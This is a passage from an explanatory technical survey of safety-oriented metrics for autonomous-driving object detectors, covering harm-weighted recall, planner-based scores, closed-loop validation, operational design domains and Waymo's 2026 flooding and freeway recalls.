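Salay and colleagues needed a detector's miss rate in one scenario, the approach to a stopped car. Most published detector scores are averages over every object in a test set, whether the object is in the vehicle's path or on a side street. Madala and Avalos Gonzalez (2023) argue in *Metrics for Machine Learning Models to Facilitate SOTIF Analysis in Autonomous Vehicles* that such scores help developers choose between models but provide little information about safety. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to weight errors by the harm they could cause.

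### Precision, recall and average precision

For each image or laser scan, a detector produces a list of boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Testers discard the boxes that score below a chosen threshold and compare the rest with boxes drawn by human annotators. A detected box that matches an annotated object is a true positive (TP), one that matches none is a false positive (FP), and an annotated object that no detected box matches is a false negative (FN).

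```
precision = TP / (TP + FP)
recall    = TP / (TP + FN)
AP        = Σ (R_n − R_{n−1}) · P_n
```

Precision is the share of reported objects that exist. Recall is the measure already used for the sign detector. A lower threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarizes this trade-off. To compute it, testers lower the threshold step by step and add up the precision P_n at each step, weighted by the gain in recall. They usually report the mean of AP over all object classes (mAP) as the main result.

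Much of the research below uses nuScenes, a set of 1,000 driving scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore. Its summary score, the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), gives half its weight to mAP and half to how accurately a detector estimates the position, size, heading, speed and attributes of the objects it finds.

All these scores depend on what counts as a match. On nuScenes, the centre of the predicted box must lie within a set distance of the object's true centre. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2022) reports that PGD, a camera-based detector, had an average precision for cars of 0.17 when the limit was half a metre and 0.83 when it was four metres.

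### Calibration

A detector is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its actual success rate. If it gives 1,000 boxes a confidence of 0.9, about 900 of them should contain real objects. A common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts the N boxes into bins by confidence and averages the gaps:

```
ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |success rate in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|
```

*Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020) notes that modern networks tend to be overconfident, and mentions temperature scaling as one remedy. This method divides the network's raw scores by a single fitted constant. For a single class of object, this does not change the order of the boxes by confidence, so AP stays the same however good or bad the calibration is.

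Calibration matters for safety when the planner acts on the detector's confidence. Suppose a planner treats hitting a pedestrian as 99 times worse than a needless stop. It should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1 percent. If the detector assigns a probability of 0.5 percent to shapes that turn out to be pedestrians 5 percent of the time, the car will drive on when it should stop.

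However, the calibration error covers only the boxes the detector reports. An object without a box has no confidence score, so a detector could be perfectly calibrated and still miss half the pedestrians.

### Two detectors with the same recall

In this example, a car is travelling at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). The test set contains 900 parked cars, each 45 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side of the car's path, and 100 pedestrians, each standing in the path 15 metres ahead.

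| | Number | Missed by detector A | Missed by detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant parked cars | 900 | 50 | 30 |
| Pedestrians in the path | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Overall recall | | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Detector B misses one in five of the people the car is about to hit, yet it has the same recall as A. Calculating recall separately for each class would reveal the difference here, but not if the 100 objects in the path were also cars.

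### Weighting by distance and time to collision

Ceccarelli and Montecchi give each object a weight κ between 0 and 1, based on its distance now (d), the closest distance at which it will pass if nothing changes speed or direction (r), and the time until it does so (t):

```
κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d / D_max)²)      κ_r and κ_t likewise, from r / R_max and t / T_max

κ   = 1 − (1 − κ_d) · (1 − κ_r) · (1 − κ_t)

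weighted recall = Σ κ over detected objects / Σ κ over all objects
```

Each term is zero beyond its limit (D_max, R_max or T_max). The numerator in the original formula uses the detector's estimates of position and speed, which the example below assumes are correct. A matching version of precision gives more weight to phantom objects close to the car, since these can cause needless braking.

With limits of 25 metres, 5 metres and 2 seconds, a parked car in the example has a weight of 0.36 and a pedestrian has a weight of 1. Weighted recall is then 0.958 for detector A and 0.927 for detector B. With limits of 20 metres, 20 metres and 8 seconds, the weight of a parked car rises to 0.99 and both detectors score 0.950. Ceccarelli and Montecchi used both sets of limits in their experiments. The second set does not separate the detectors here because a single high term makes κ high, and an object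 that will pass 4 metres away is well inside a 20-metre limit.

Nine detectors were tested on the cars in the nuScenes validation scenes, with 1,500 combinations of limits. When a detection had to be within half a metre of a car to count as a match, the weighted ranking differed from the AP ranking in 567 combinations. When it could be up to four metres away, the rankings differed in 1,425. In one case with a two-metre matching distance, the detector with the best AP came fourth in the weighted ranking.

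These results suggest that weighting mostly reorders detectors that had nearly equal scores before weighting. In that two-metre case, the detectors in second, third and fourth place were within 0.0002 of each other. At half a metre, the two camera-only detectors stayed at the bottom whatever the limits.

Other metrics in this family differ in what they treat as dangerous:

- *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) uses no weights. It divides objects into groups by collision risk and reports a separate recall for each, including one for objects at imminent risk of collision.
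- *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts an object as critical if it is closer than a calculated safe following distance, and also scores how long the system takes to detect it.
- *EPSM* (2025) adds the severity of the collision that a missed detection could cause, and scores errors in lane detection as well.

Time to collision usually assumes that each person or vehicle will keep its current speed and direction, so a child standing at the kerb is not on a collision course until the first step into the road. *A Safety-Adapted Loss for Pedestrian Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) points to an alternative, reachability analysis, which works out every position that a person or vehicle could reach within a given time. This includes the child, but also many objects that will never come near the car.

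### Boxes in the wrong place

A detector can also find an object but misjudge where it is. Standard overlap scores treat a two-metre error the same in either direction, but placing a truck two metres too far away may make the car brake too late, while placing it two metres too close only makes the car drive more cautiously.

*Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by giving more weight to the parts of an object nearest the car. Each point in the object's true outline gets the weight (car's distance to the object's centre / car's distance to the point)^α, and a larger α favours the near side more strongly. The score, EC-IoU, is the weighted overlap between the true and predicted boxes divided by their correspondingly weighted union.

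EC-IoU has been used to evaluate a detector that combines a car's sensors with roadside ones. Adding roadside lidar to the lidar version raised its mAP from 57.0 to 67.5 percent when measured with ordinary overlap, but only from 55.1 to 55.8 percent with EC-IoU. The combined system found more objects but tended to place them slightly too far from the car.

Liao and colleagues also trained SparseDrive, a network that perceives and plans, with EC-IoU as an additional training objective. The collision rate of its planned paths on nuScenes fell from 0.111 to 0.078 percent, averaged over ten training runs, while its NDS fell from 52.4 to 51.5 percent. A developer selecting by NDS would have rejected the version with fewer collisions. However, the collisions were measured against recorded traffic, which could not react to the planned paths.

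### Counting errors that change the plan

Planner-based metrics avoid setting weights by hand. Testers run a planner twice on the same scene, once with the annotated objects and once with the detector's output, and compare the results. The best-known metric of this kind, planning KL-divergence or PKL, comes from *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* (2020). It uses a learned planner that gives a probability for each position where the car might be at each future moment:

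```
PKL = Σ_t Σ_x p_t(x) · ln( p_t(x) / q_t(x) )
```

Here p_t(x) is the probability of position x at time t given the true objects, and q_t(x) is the probability given the detected ones. Suppose the planner gives a 90 percent chance of stopping and a 10 percent chance of driving on when it knows a pedestrian is ahead, and the reverse when the detector misses the pedestrian. For a single time step, the miss adds 0.9 · ln 9 − 0.1 · ln 9, or about 1.76. Missing a parked car that does not affect the plan adds nothing.

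The result depends on the confidence threshold and on the planner, which may be wrong. *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics* (2020) found that as the threshold rose, PKL first improved because phantom objects disappeared, then worsened as real objects disappeared too.

Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2024), in *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, compared PKL with the κ weights on nuScenes. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.32 over 894 moments from the dataset. It rose to 0.60 when they removed nearby detections and used only scenes with at most four cars.

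The κ-based score and PKL can conflict. In one scene, the car is turning right at a junction while two other cars cross in front of it. The κ-based score clearly favoured one detector (0.96 to 0.69), but PKL favoured the other (3.7 to 0.7, where lower is better). Deleting the closest car from the first detector's output improved its PKL from 3.7 to 3.3, because the resulting plan happened to be closer to the one based on the true objects. A lower PKL therefore does not always mean that the detector has missed fewer dangerous objects.

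### Scoring a run of frames

Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, score the whole period for which a system misses an object or reports a phantom. For each frame i they calculate the braking needed to avoid a collision. If the object keeps a constant speed, this is

```
a_i = Δv² / (2 · (R_i − Δv · t_react))

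missed object:   MDR = largest a_i during the miss
phantom object:  FSR = duration × average a_i
```

Δv is the closing speed, R_i the distance and t_react the reaction time, 0.3 seconds in their tests. For the pedestrian in the example above, 15 metres from a car moving at 10 metres per second, the required braking is 4.2 m/s². If the detector misses the pedestrian for another five frames, at ten frames a second, the distance falls to 10 metres and the required braking rises to 7.1 m/s². After seven frames it is 10 m/s², about the limit for tyres on a dry road.

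FSR measures how much speed a car would lose by braking for something that is not there. In one recording, a phantom object persisted for 19 seconds. The car would have braked only gently, at no more than 1.6 m/s², but it would have lost 7.2 m/s (26 km/h) in total.

Kaul and colleagues compared three perception systems on the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets. For cars on nuScenes, CenterPoint produced more phantoms than AB3DMOT (about 40,200 to 36,200), but its total FSR was a third lower because its phantoms required less braking. On Argoverse 2, CenterPoint's total was more than twice AB3DMOT's. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, had by far the lowest total FSR on both datasets, but on nuScenes it missed the most cars that required hard braking, 919 against 696 for AB3DMOT.

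Those counts greatly overestimate the danger. The method first uses reachability analysis to select objects that could collide with the ego vehicle, and this step ignores lanes. About 90 percent of the missed nuScenes cars that it rated critical were outside the ego vehicle's path, typically more than 20 metres to the side. Kaul and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to find failures worth examining, not to certify safety.

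### Perceptual uncertainty

All the metrics so far begin by classifying each output as right or wrong. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (Czarnecki and Salay, 2019) proposes treating perception as measurement. An engineer who measures a length reports a value and an uncertainty, and a perception system could likewise report how likely each possible state of the world is. For example, it might report a probability of 0.6 that a pedestrian at the kerb is standing still and 0.4 that the pedestrian is starting to walk. Safety requirements would then specify which facts the system must establish and how much uncertainty is acceptable in each driving situation.

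Their proposal includes no formula. A standard choice is the logarithmic score, where s_i is the true state in case i and z_i is the sensor data:

```
L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(s_i | z_i)
```

If the pedestrian starts to walk, the system above scores 0.92 for this case. A system that had given walking a probability of 0.01 would score 4.6. Unlike a count of right and wrong answers, the measure penalizes confident errors heavily. But the measure is not weighted by harm, so developers would have to calculate it separately for situations that matter to safety.

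Test results are only part of the evidence in this approach. Czarnecki and Salay list seven sources of uncertainty: the definition of the concept, the coverage of the development data, the difficulty of the scene, the sensors, the labelling, the model, and differences between development and operation. Some of these can make a test score misleading. For instance, if annotators disagree about whether someone sitting on a parked motorcycle is a pedestrian, part of the measured error comes from the labels.

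### Do better scores mean fewer collisions?

Researchers test whether any of these scores predicts harm by putting detectors into a complete driving system and running it in a simulator. These tests are closed-loop, meaning that the car's actions change what its sensors detect next.

Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, did this with 16 lidar detectors in the CARLA simulator. They trained eight designs and saved each one halfway through training and at the end. Each detector drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres through dense traffic, with the same tracker and planner. The table gives the strength of the correlation between each score and the number of collisions:

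| Score | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| AP weighted by inverse distance | 0.955 |
| NDS | 0.907 |
| AP | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned path | 0.770 |
| Change in the path's end point | 0.653 |

Giving more weight to nearby objects helped, and the two planner-based scores did worst. Both were simpler than PKL because they measured only how many metres the planned path moved, so the result does not show how well PKL would do. A path can also move several metres without becoming dangerous.

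The ranking is uncertain because, with 16 detectors, a correlation of 0.90 has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.74 to 0.97. Including half-trained versions also widened the range of quality, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Weighting by distance reduced the correlation with the overall driving score, because it favours defensive cars that complete less of the route.

Liao and colleagues report weaker correlations for the standard scores in their own closed-loop tests, at 0.70 for mAP and 0.81 for NDS. The average of NDS and their own measure, introduced in *USC* (2022), had the highest correlation, at 0.93. Their measure checks whether the predicted box covers the whole object as seen from the car and is no farther away than the object. The difference between 0.70 and 0.90 for much the same standard metric suggests that such correlations depend on the detectors,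 simulator and planner used.

Even a strong correlation is not enough to convert a score into a number of crashes. Liao and colleagues try this for a road junction with 5.48 collisions a year. They multiply an assumed correlation of 0.8 by the ratio of the spread in collisions to the spread in detection scores, and conclude that roadside sensors would prevent 51 percent of the collisions. For the spread in collisions they use √5.48, which is the chance variation in a yearly count and is unrelated to differences between detectors. The same calculation for ten such junctions together gives 16 percent. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate rests on strong assumptions.

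More recent studies of whole driving models are less encouraging about scores from recorded data:

- *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compared eight driving methods on two benchmarks. A composite score from recorded scenes had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving quality, but its collision component reached only 0.45, because most methods already scored close to the maximum.
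- *iPad* (2025) tested 20 saved versions of one driving model. Those with better collision scores on recorded data tended to drive *worse* in closed loop. A possible reason is that the recorded vehicles did not react to the car.
- *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) examined models that combine vision, language and driving. In simulated scenes with an obstacle, the planned path ran into it 58 percent of the time at familiar sites and 65 percent at new ones. The problem got worse when the system could replan as it approached. Better perception scores would not reveal this failure, which arises between seeing an obstacle and acting on it.

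These results are compatible with those from CARLA. A detection score can distinguish a poor detector from a good one but fail to rank two good ones, and developers close to release are usually choosing between good ones.

Collisions are also too rare to settle such a choice without many drives. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) tested several ways of running a detector, each on 155 simulated routes driven three times. Over its 465 drives, each version had between two and eight collisions that braking could have prevented. If the versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine. The versions differed more clearly in how often they failed to brake when they needed to, which is more common than a crash and still depends on the whole system.

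### Who decides what is dangerous?

A common objection to weighted metrics is that the weights are a designer's guess about harm. The earlier example supports this, since changing the limits raised the weight given to the parked cars from 0.36 to 0.99 and erased the difference between the two detectors. A developer could try many limits and publish the most flattering result.

Defenders of weighting reply that unweighted metrics also contain a guess. Ordinary recall gives a distant parked car the same weight as a pedestrian in the vehicle's path, and few people would choose those weights explicitly. Standard scores also depend on less visible choices, such as ignoring objects more than 50 metres away or counting a box as correct when it is four metres off.

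The reply is correct that nobody can avoid choosing weights, but it does not justify any particular set. The natural weight for an error is the probability that it leads to harm, multiplied by the severity of that harm. Multiplying each error's weight by how often the error occurs, then adding the results, gives the expected harm, which is the quantity a safety target limits. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to estimate the probability of harm for a stopped car. Ceccarelli and Montecchi state that their κ values are not probabilities, so a weighted recall of 0.96 cannot be used to check whether a system meets a limit on crashes.

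Until better weights exist, developers can set the limits before testing, show how the ranking changes under other plausible limits, and report recall separately for the most dangerous group. In the invented example, readers can interpret detector B's pedestrian recall of 0.80 without weights.

### What the test set leaves out

None of these metrics can register an error on an object that is not in the test set. Developers therefore also measure the data. One measure is *k-projection coverage*, which uses labels for conditions such as weather, light and type of road:

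```
coverage_k = combinations of k label values present in the data / all possible combinations of k
```

Checking every full combination of label values is usually impractical. If ten labels describe a pedestrian (age, clothing, posture, mobility aid and so on) and each has four values, there are over a million full combinations but only 720 pairs of values from different labels. With k = 2, the test set needs at least one example of each pair.

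*Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components* (Sahu and Carlan, 2024) applied the measure to a network that finds railway tracks in images. The test data covered 712 of 714 pairs, or 99.7 percent, but the weather labels included only sun, cloud and rain, not fog. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog to the test images, the network's overlap score fell from 58 to 44 percent. In a second test, on stop signs, artificial snow raised the miss rate from 3.3 to 32.6 percent. Real fog and snow may be easier or harder for a network than the artificial kind, but both tests revealed weaknesses that the original scores did not reflect.

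High coverage means little if the list of labels is incomplete. Coverage also doesn't measure how many examples a test set contains, because a single image is enough to cover a pair of labels. A test set with one wheelchair user at night covers that combination, but recall measured on one person can only be 0 or 1. Even if the detector finds all 30 such people in a larger test set, its true miss rate could be as high as 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Developers therefore need a minimum number of examples for each group as well as a coverage figure. They also need accurate labels. Czarnecki and Salay suggest recording how often annotators disagree, which can show where the definition of a pedestrian is unclear.

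## Limiting the operating conditions

If a network performs badly in fog, its developer can collect foggy images and retrain it, or keep the vehicle out of fog. The second option changes the mix of inputs the network receives without changing the network. Engineers write such limits into the *operational design domain* (ODD), the conditions in which a system is designed to operate, such as place, weather, light and speed.

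### Writing down the limits

ISO 34503, a 2023 standard for describing these domains, sorts conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements. The last group includes moving objects and the speed of the vehicle itself. For an invented robotaxi, part of the description might look like this:

| Group | Condition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Area | Mapped streets inside the city boundary |
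| Scenery | Road type | No motorways, no level crossings |
| Environment | Rain | At most 5 mm per hour |
| Environment | Visibility | At least 100 metres |
| Moving objects | Road users | Vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, but no horses |
| Own speed | Maximum | 50 km/h, or 30 km/h in rain |

In practice, operating conditions are often described more loosely. In 2018 California gave Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, a permit to test cars with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), the permit covered city streets, rural roads and highways with 65 mph speed limits, by day and night, in fog and light rain. The geographic limit is usually drawn on a map. The map for Northern California, in a document from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), includes an extension that the Department of Motor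 Vehicles (DMV) approved on 21 November 2025.

Terms such as "light rain" are open to interpretation, so a useful limit needs a measurable quantity. Limits also depend on each other. With a reaction time of one second and braking at 4 m/s², a car needs 38 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 124 metres from 100 km/h. Fog with 100 metres of visibility could therefore be within the operating domain at 50 km/h but outside it at 100 km/h.

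Operators can enforce some limits much better than others. They choose the streets and the speed, and they can measure or forecast the weather with some error. They cannot control whether a rider on a horse appears, so excluding horses from the operating conditions works only on streets where horses do not go.

### Exposure times failure probability

To find out which limits are worth having, engineers divide the domain into *situations*. Each situation is one combination of conditions, for example rain at night. The risk is then a weighted sum:

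```
R = Σ e_s · p_s
```

The exposure e_s is the share of operation that falls in situation s, and p_s is the probability of failure there. The two must use the same unit. If p_s is the chance of missing a pedestrian per encounter, e_s must be a share of encounters rather than hours, because fewer people may walk in fog. Where failures differ in severity, each term also needs a factor for the harm.

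Suppose a detector has the exposures and failure probabilities in this table, both per encounter with a pedestrian:

| Situation | Exposure | Failure probability | Risk with no limit | Risk with fog excluded | Risk if one fifth of fog goes unrecognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.000090 | 0.000090 | 0.000090 |
| Rain | 0.09 | 0.0005 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 |
| Fog | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000100 | 0 | 0.000020 |
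| Total | | | 0.000235 | 0.000135 | 0.000155 |

Fog accounts for 1 percent of the encounters and 43 percent of the risk. Excluding it lowers the total by 43 percent if the vehicle recognises all fog, and by 34 percent if it misses a fifth. (Both totals are per original encounter. Divided by the encounters that remain, they rise slightly, to 0.000136 and 0.000156.)

The last column is calculated as if the unrecognised fog were as hard for the detector as the rest. It may be easier, if the vehicle misses only thin fog. But if the vehicle detects fog with the same camera it uses to find pedestrians, a single fault, such as a misted lens, could impair both tasks. If the failure probability in the unrecognised fifth were 0.03, the total would be 0.000195, and the restriction would have removed only 17 percent of the risk. The calculation therefore has to include how well a vehicle notices that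 it has crossed a limit, and measuring this is a task for runtime monitors.

The exposures depend on the place. In a coastal city where a tenth of the encounters happen in fog, and correspondingly fewer in clear weather, the same detector would have a total risk of 0.001126, nearly five times that in the first city. With fog fully excluded, the risk per remaining encounter would be 0.00014, almost the same as in the first city. A restriction can therefore make a risk estimate easier to transfer to a new place, provided the vehicle also recognises the excluded condition there.

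The zero in the table is also optimistic because fog can arrive while the vehicle is on the road, and the vehicle then has to drive through some of it to reach a safe place to stop. The formula also omits what stranded passengers might do next, such as driving home in the fog themselves.

A limit on the total alone would allow very poor performance in rare situations. If fog occurred in one encounter in 10,000, the detector could miss every pedestrian in fog and add only 0.0001 to the total, the same as in the first column. To protect people who walk in fog, developers need to limit p_s in each situation as well as the total.

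### Estimating performance in each situation

In practice nobody hands the developer the failure probabilities. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, estimate them by counting successes and failures separately in each situation. The counts can come from tests, or from *shadow mode*, in which a network runs in a vehicle but has no influence on it. The method uses subjective logic, a version of probability theory that sets aside a share of belief for what is not yet known:

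```
belief in success    b = r / (r + s + 2)
belief in failure    d = s / (r + s + 2)
uncertainty          u = 2 / (r + s + 2)
expected success     E = b + a · u
```

Here r and s are the numbers of successes and failures, and a is a prior guess, normally 0.5. Without data, u is 1 and E equals a. With a = 0.5, the expected value E is the same as in a standard Bayesian estimate that initially treats all success rates as equally likely.

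When the situation is uncertain, the method divides each failure among the possible situations according to their probabilities. If the vehicle estimates an 80 percent chance of rain, a failure adds 0.8 to the count for rain and 0.2 to the count for dry weather. The method then uses the exposure formula to combine the situations into one overall estimate, weighting each by how often it occurs and propagating the uncertainty.

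Herd and colleagues first checked the method on simulated data, with eight combinations of rain, wind and time of day whose failure rates they had set themselves. Over 5,000 simulated cycles, the estimates converged on the true rates, and the rare situations kept wider margins. They then applied it to a real detector, YOLOv12-Large, trained on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 labelled driving images. They sorted the 10,000 validation images by weather and time of day, and counted each labelled person as one trial:

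| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.0833 |

The pooled recall of 0.653 is a good estimate for clear days but much too high for fog. In fog at dawn or dusk, the detector found 5 of 22 people, a raw recall of 0.227, or 0.25 after including the prior guess. If the 22 cases were independent, the true recall would lie between about 0.10 and 0.44 with 95 percent probability. Even this small sample therefore gives reason to suspect a real weakness, though several of the 22 people may appear in the same photograph, which would widen the range. The estimate for fog also depends somewhat on the prior. A pessimistic guess of 0.1 gives an expected recall of 0.217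 and an optimistic guess of 0.9 gives 0.283, while the estimate for clear days hardly changes.

In the most extreme case, the images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Raw recall is zero, whereas the method gives 0.333 with an uncertainty of 0.667. An uncertainty this high means that more images of trucks in fog should be collected.

Herd and colleagues suggest that a developer could respond to the fog result by restricting operation or testing more. A developer who saw only the pooled recall would have no reason to do either, because the 22 people in the fog result are 0.09 percent of the total, and leaving them out raises the pooled recall only from 0.6532 to 0.6536.

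### A 21-fold difference in uncertainty

When Herd and colleagues recombined all the situations, the overall expected recall was the same as the pooled one, because the weights came from the same images. But for people, the stated uncertainty was 21 times larger than the pooled one (0.00174 against 0.000081), which converts to a 95 percent margin of nearly 3 percentage points instead of about 0.6. For bicycles, cars and trucks, the uncertainty was 15 to 25 times larger.

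They take this to mean that the pooled estimate can be overconfident, which is true if the mix of conditions on the road differs from the mix in the images. If the mixes match, the narrow margin is correct for the average. The size of the ratio also depends on how finely the analyst divides the domain. In a plain weighted sum, a situation with n of the N people has a weight of n/N and an uncertainty of about 2/n, so it contributes about 2/N, which equals the uncertainty of the entire pooled estimate. Splitting the same images into twice as many situations would therefore roughly double the ratio. The separate estimates for each situation are more informative than the ratio.

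### When the weather label is wrong

The estimates depend on correctly labelled conditions. To test this, Herd and colleagues moved between 0 and 50 percent of the clear-day results into another situation, as a faulty weather classifier might. The estimate for snowy nights, which had plenty of data, rose moderately. The estimate for fog at dawn or dusk rose visibly even after a small transfer.

Even a small rate of mislabelling can distort the estimate for a rare condition. If 1% of the clear-day results are mislabelled as fog, they add about 28 people found and 15 missed to a cell with only 22 real cases. Under the formula, this raises the expected recall in fog from 0.25 to 0.51 and lowers the uncertainty from 0.083 to 0.030. Herd and colleagues conclude that mislabelling mainly blurs the differences between situations and doesn't produce falsely precise estimates. That seems fair for snowy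 nights, but in fog the estimate becomes both much too high and more certain. Rare, dangerous conditions are also where a developer would most want to rely on the estimate.

The method has other limits, however the situations are divided. It does not weight misses by danger, so a recall of 0.65 is not a p_s for the risk formula. It also gives old results full weight even if the network's performance drifts. The number of situations grows quickly too, since ten conditions with three values each give 59,049 situations, more than twice the number of people in the validation images. Herd and colleagues propose grouping situations in a hierarchy, which would let those with little data share evidence, but this brings back some of the pooling that the method was meant to avoid.

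### Six families of scenario metrics

A situation describes conditions. Testers also need events, such as a car cutting in from the left in the rain, and they call the combination a scenario. Many metrics exist for describing and choosing scenarios, which de Gelder, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles*, sort into six families:

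- *Completeness* is the extent to which the description of a scenario contains everything needed to run or analyse it. A description without vehicle speeds is incomplete. Whether it also needs the colour of the car ahead depends on whether the system under test reacts to colour. This is the least developed family, with no agreed definition.
- *Coverage* is the extent to which a set of scenarios addresses a given ODD.
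- *Criticality* metrics rate the danger in a whole event, with measures such as time to collision that also serve to weight detection errors.
- *Diversity* metrics compare scenarios with each other. One measure is the distance between their parameters (speeds, gaps, angles), and another is the number of edits that would turn one vehicle's path into another's. Testers can skip near-duplicates.
- *Exposure* is how often a scenario occurs in real traffic, usually as encounters per hour or per kilometre in recorded driving.
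- *Complexity* is the degree of challenge for a driver or an automated system. One formula for human drivers adds the number of actions a task requires to the number of ways of doing it, and multiplies the sum by the number of outside stimuli.

Exposure supplies the weights e_s in the risk formula. ISO 26262 grades exposure only in classes that differ by about a factor of ten, which is too coarse for the sum, so developers estimate it from driving data. The tails of the distributions matter in these estimates. A UN regulation for automated lane keeping requires systems to avoid collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. For cut-ins, one line of research defines "foreseeable" as the range containing 99 percent of each parameter's values, assuming the parameters are independent. But impatient drivers tend to cut in both fast and close, so such cut-ins can be more common than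 independence implies. De Gelder and colleagues describe later methods that drop the assumption or model the extreme values separately.

Criticality, complexity and diversity mainly help testers decide where to focus their effort. A system fails more often on tests chosen for difficulty than in ordinary traffic, so its overall failure rate on those tests is not an estimate of risk. Testers have to calculate the failure rate within each situation and then apply the exposure weights. Choosing the number of tests for each situation is part of estimating residual risk.

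### Full coverage of an incomplete list

Safety arguments rely most on coverage metrics, which are easy to overinterpret. According to the review, Alexander and colleagues proposed early on that a coverage metric should be a percentage that can realistically reach 100. This rules out kilometres driven, which has no upper limit, but several later metrics meet the requirement, such as the share of predefined states that the tests have reached.

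To make 100 percent coverage achievable, somebody has to settle the list of operating conditions before testing begins. A full score then shows that the tests reached every condition on the list, but not that the list is complete, because the calculation uses only listed conditions. Sahu and Carlan's railway data, for example, had almost full coverage but no label for fog. A developer could even raise the score by deleting the conditions that the tests had missed.

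A coverage score can also be high when many combinations of the listed conditions haven't been tested. One of the methods in the review checks the values of each parameter separately, so with four speeds and four intensities of rain, four tests could give full coverage even though there are sixteen combinations. A low score can be harmless if the missing combinations don't need testing, such as rain inside a tunnel.

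Other researchers try to estimate what is missing by looking at how much new data still adds. One method counts the distinct sequences of manoeuvres in recorded traffic. Its users expect the count to level off as the recordings grow, but nobody knows in advance at what level. Another method fits a curve to the growth of the space covered, extrapolates to the total, and divides the space covered so far by that total. The resulting percentage is an improvement because it measures coverage against more than the list, but it depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

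Both methods can detect that a scenario is new only if it differs in a quantity that someone chose to record. If a database has no field for the depth of water on the road, a flooded street is recorded as a wet one and does not add to the count of new scenarios. Finding the missing fields requires expert review and records from the system's operation.

### Flooded roads

Flooding led to one of the clearest official cases of a developer tightening an ODD. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator. The flood swept the car into a creek, The Next Web reports. This happened in San Antonio, where another empty Waymo car had become stranded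 in floodwater earlier that month, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026). Nobody was hurt in either incident.

Waymo changed what the notice calls the "approved scope of operation" of its driving system the same day. It used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more of the times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. It applied the change to all 3,791 affected vehicles and later classed it as the interim remedy of a recall, with the final remedy still in development.

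The water detector had worked, so this case would have counted as a success in a table of detection rates by situation. The risk formula's p_s therefore has to reflect the vehicle's behavior as well as its perception output.

The new limit also depended on forecasts and locations rather than on the presence of water. The Next Web reports that a later storm in Atlanta flooded streets before the National Weather Service had issued a flash flood alert, and that the restriction did not prevent another incident. As in the unrecognised fifth of the fog, the vehicle was still operating in an excluded condition, here because the signal meant to indicate that condition came too late.

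### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway driving shows how hard it is to decide how much to restrict a system's operating conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix on 11 and 19 April in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its operations handled closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction. Either the system had not recognised the zone, or it had prioritised avoiding some other hazard. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, started updating their software on 16 June and began to return to freeways on 25 June.

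On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). This time the regulator set the limit, with the DMV barring Waymo from the state's freeways from 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and repeated incursions despite corrective actions (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). By the end of the month, it had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles twice, once over closed freeway lanes and once over a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026).

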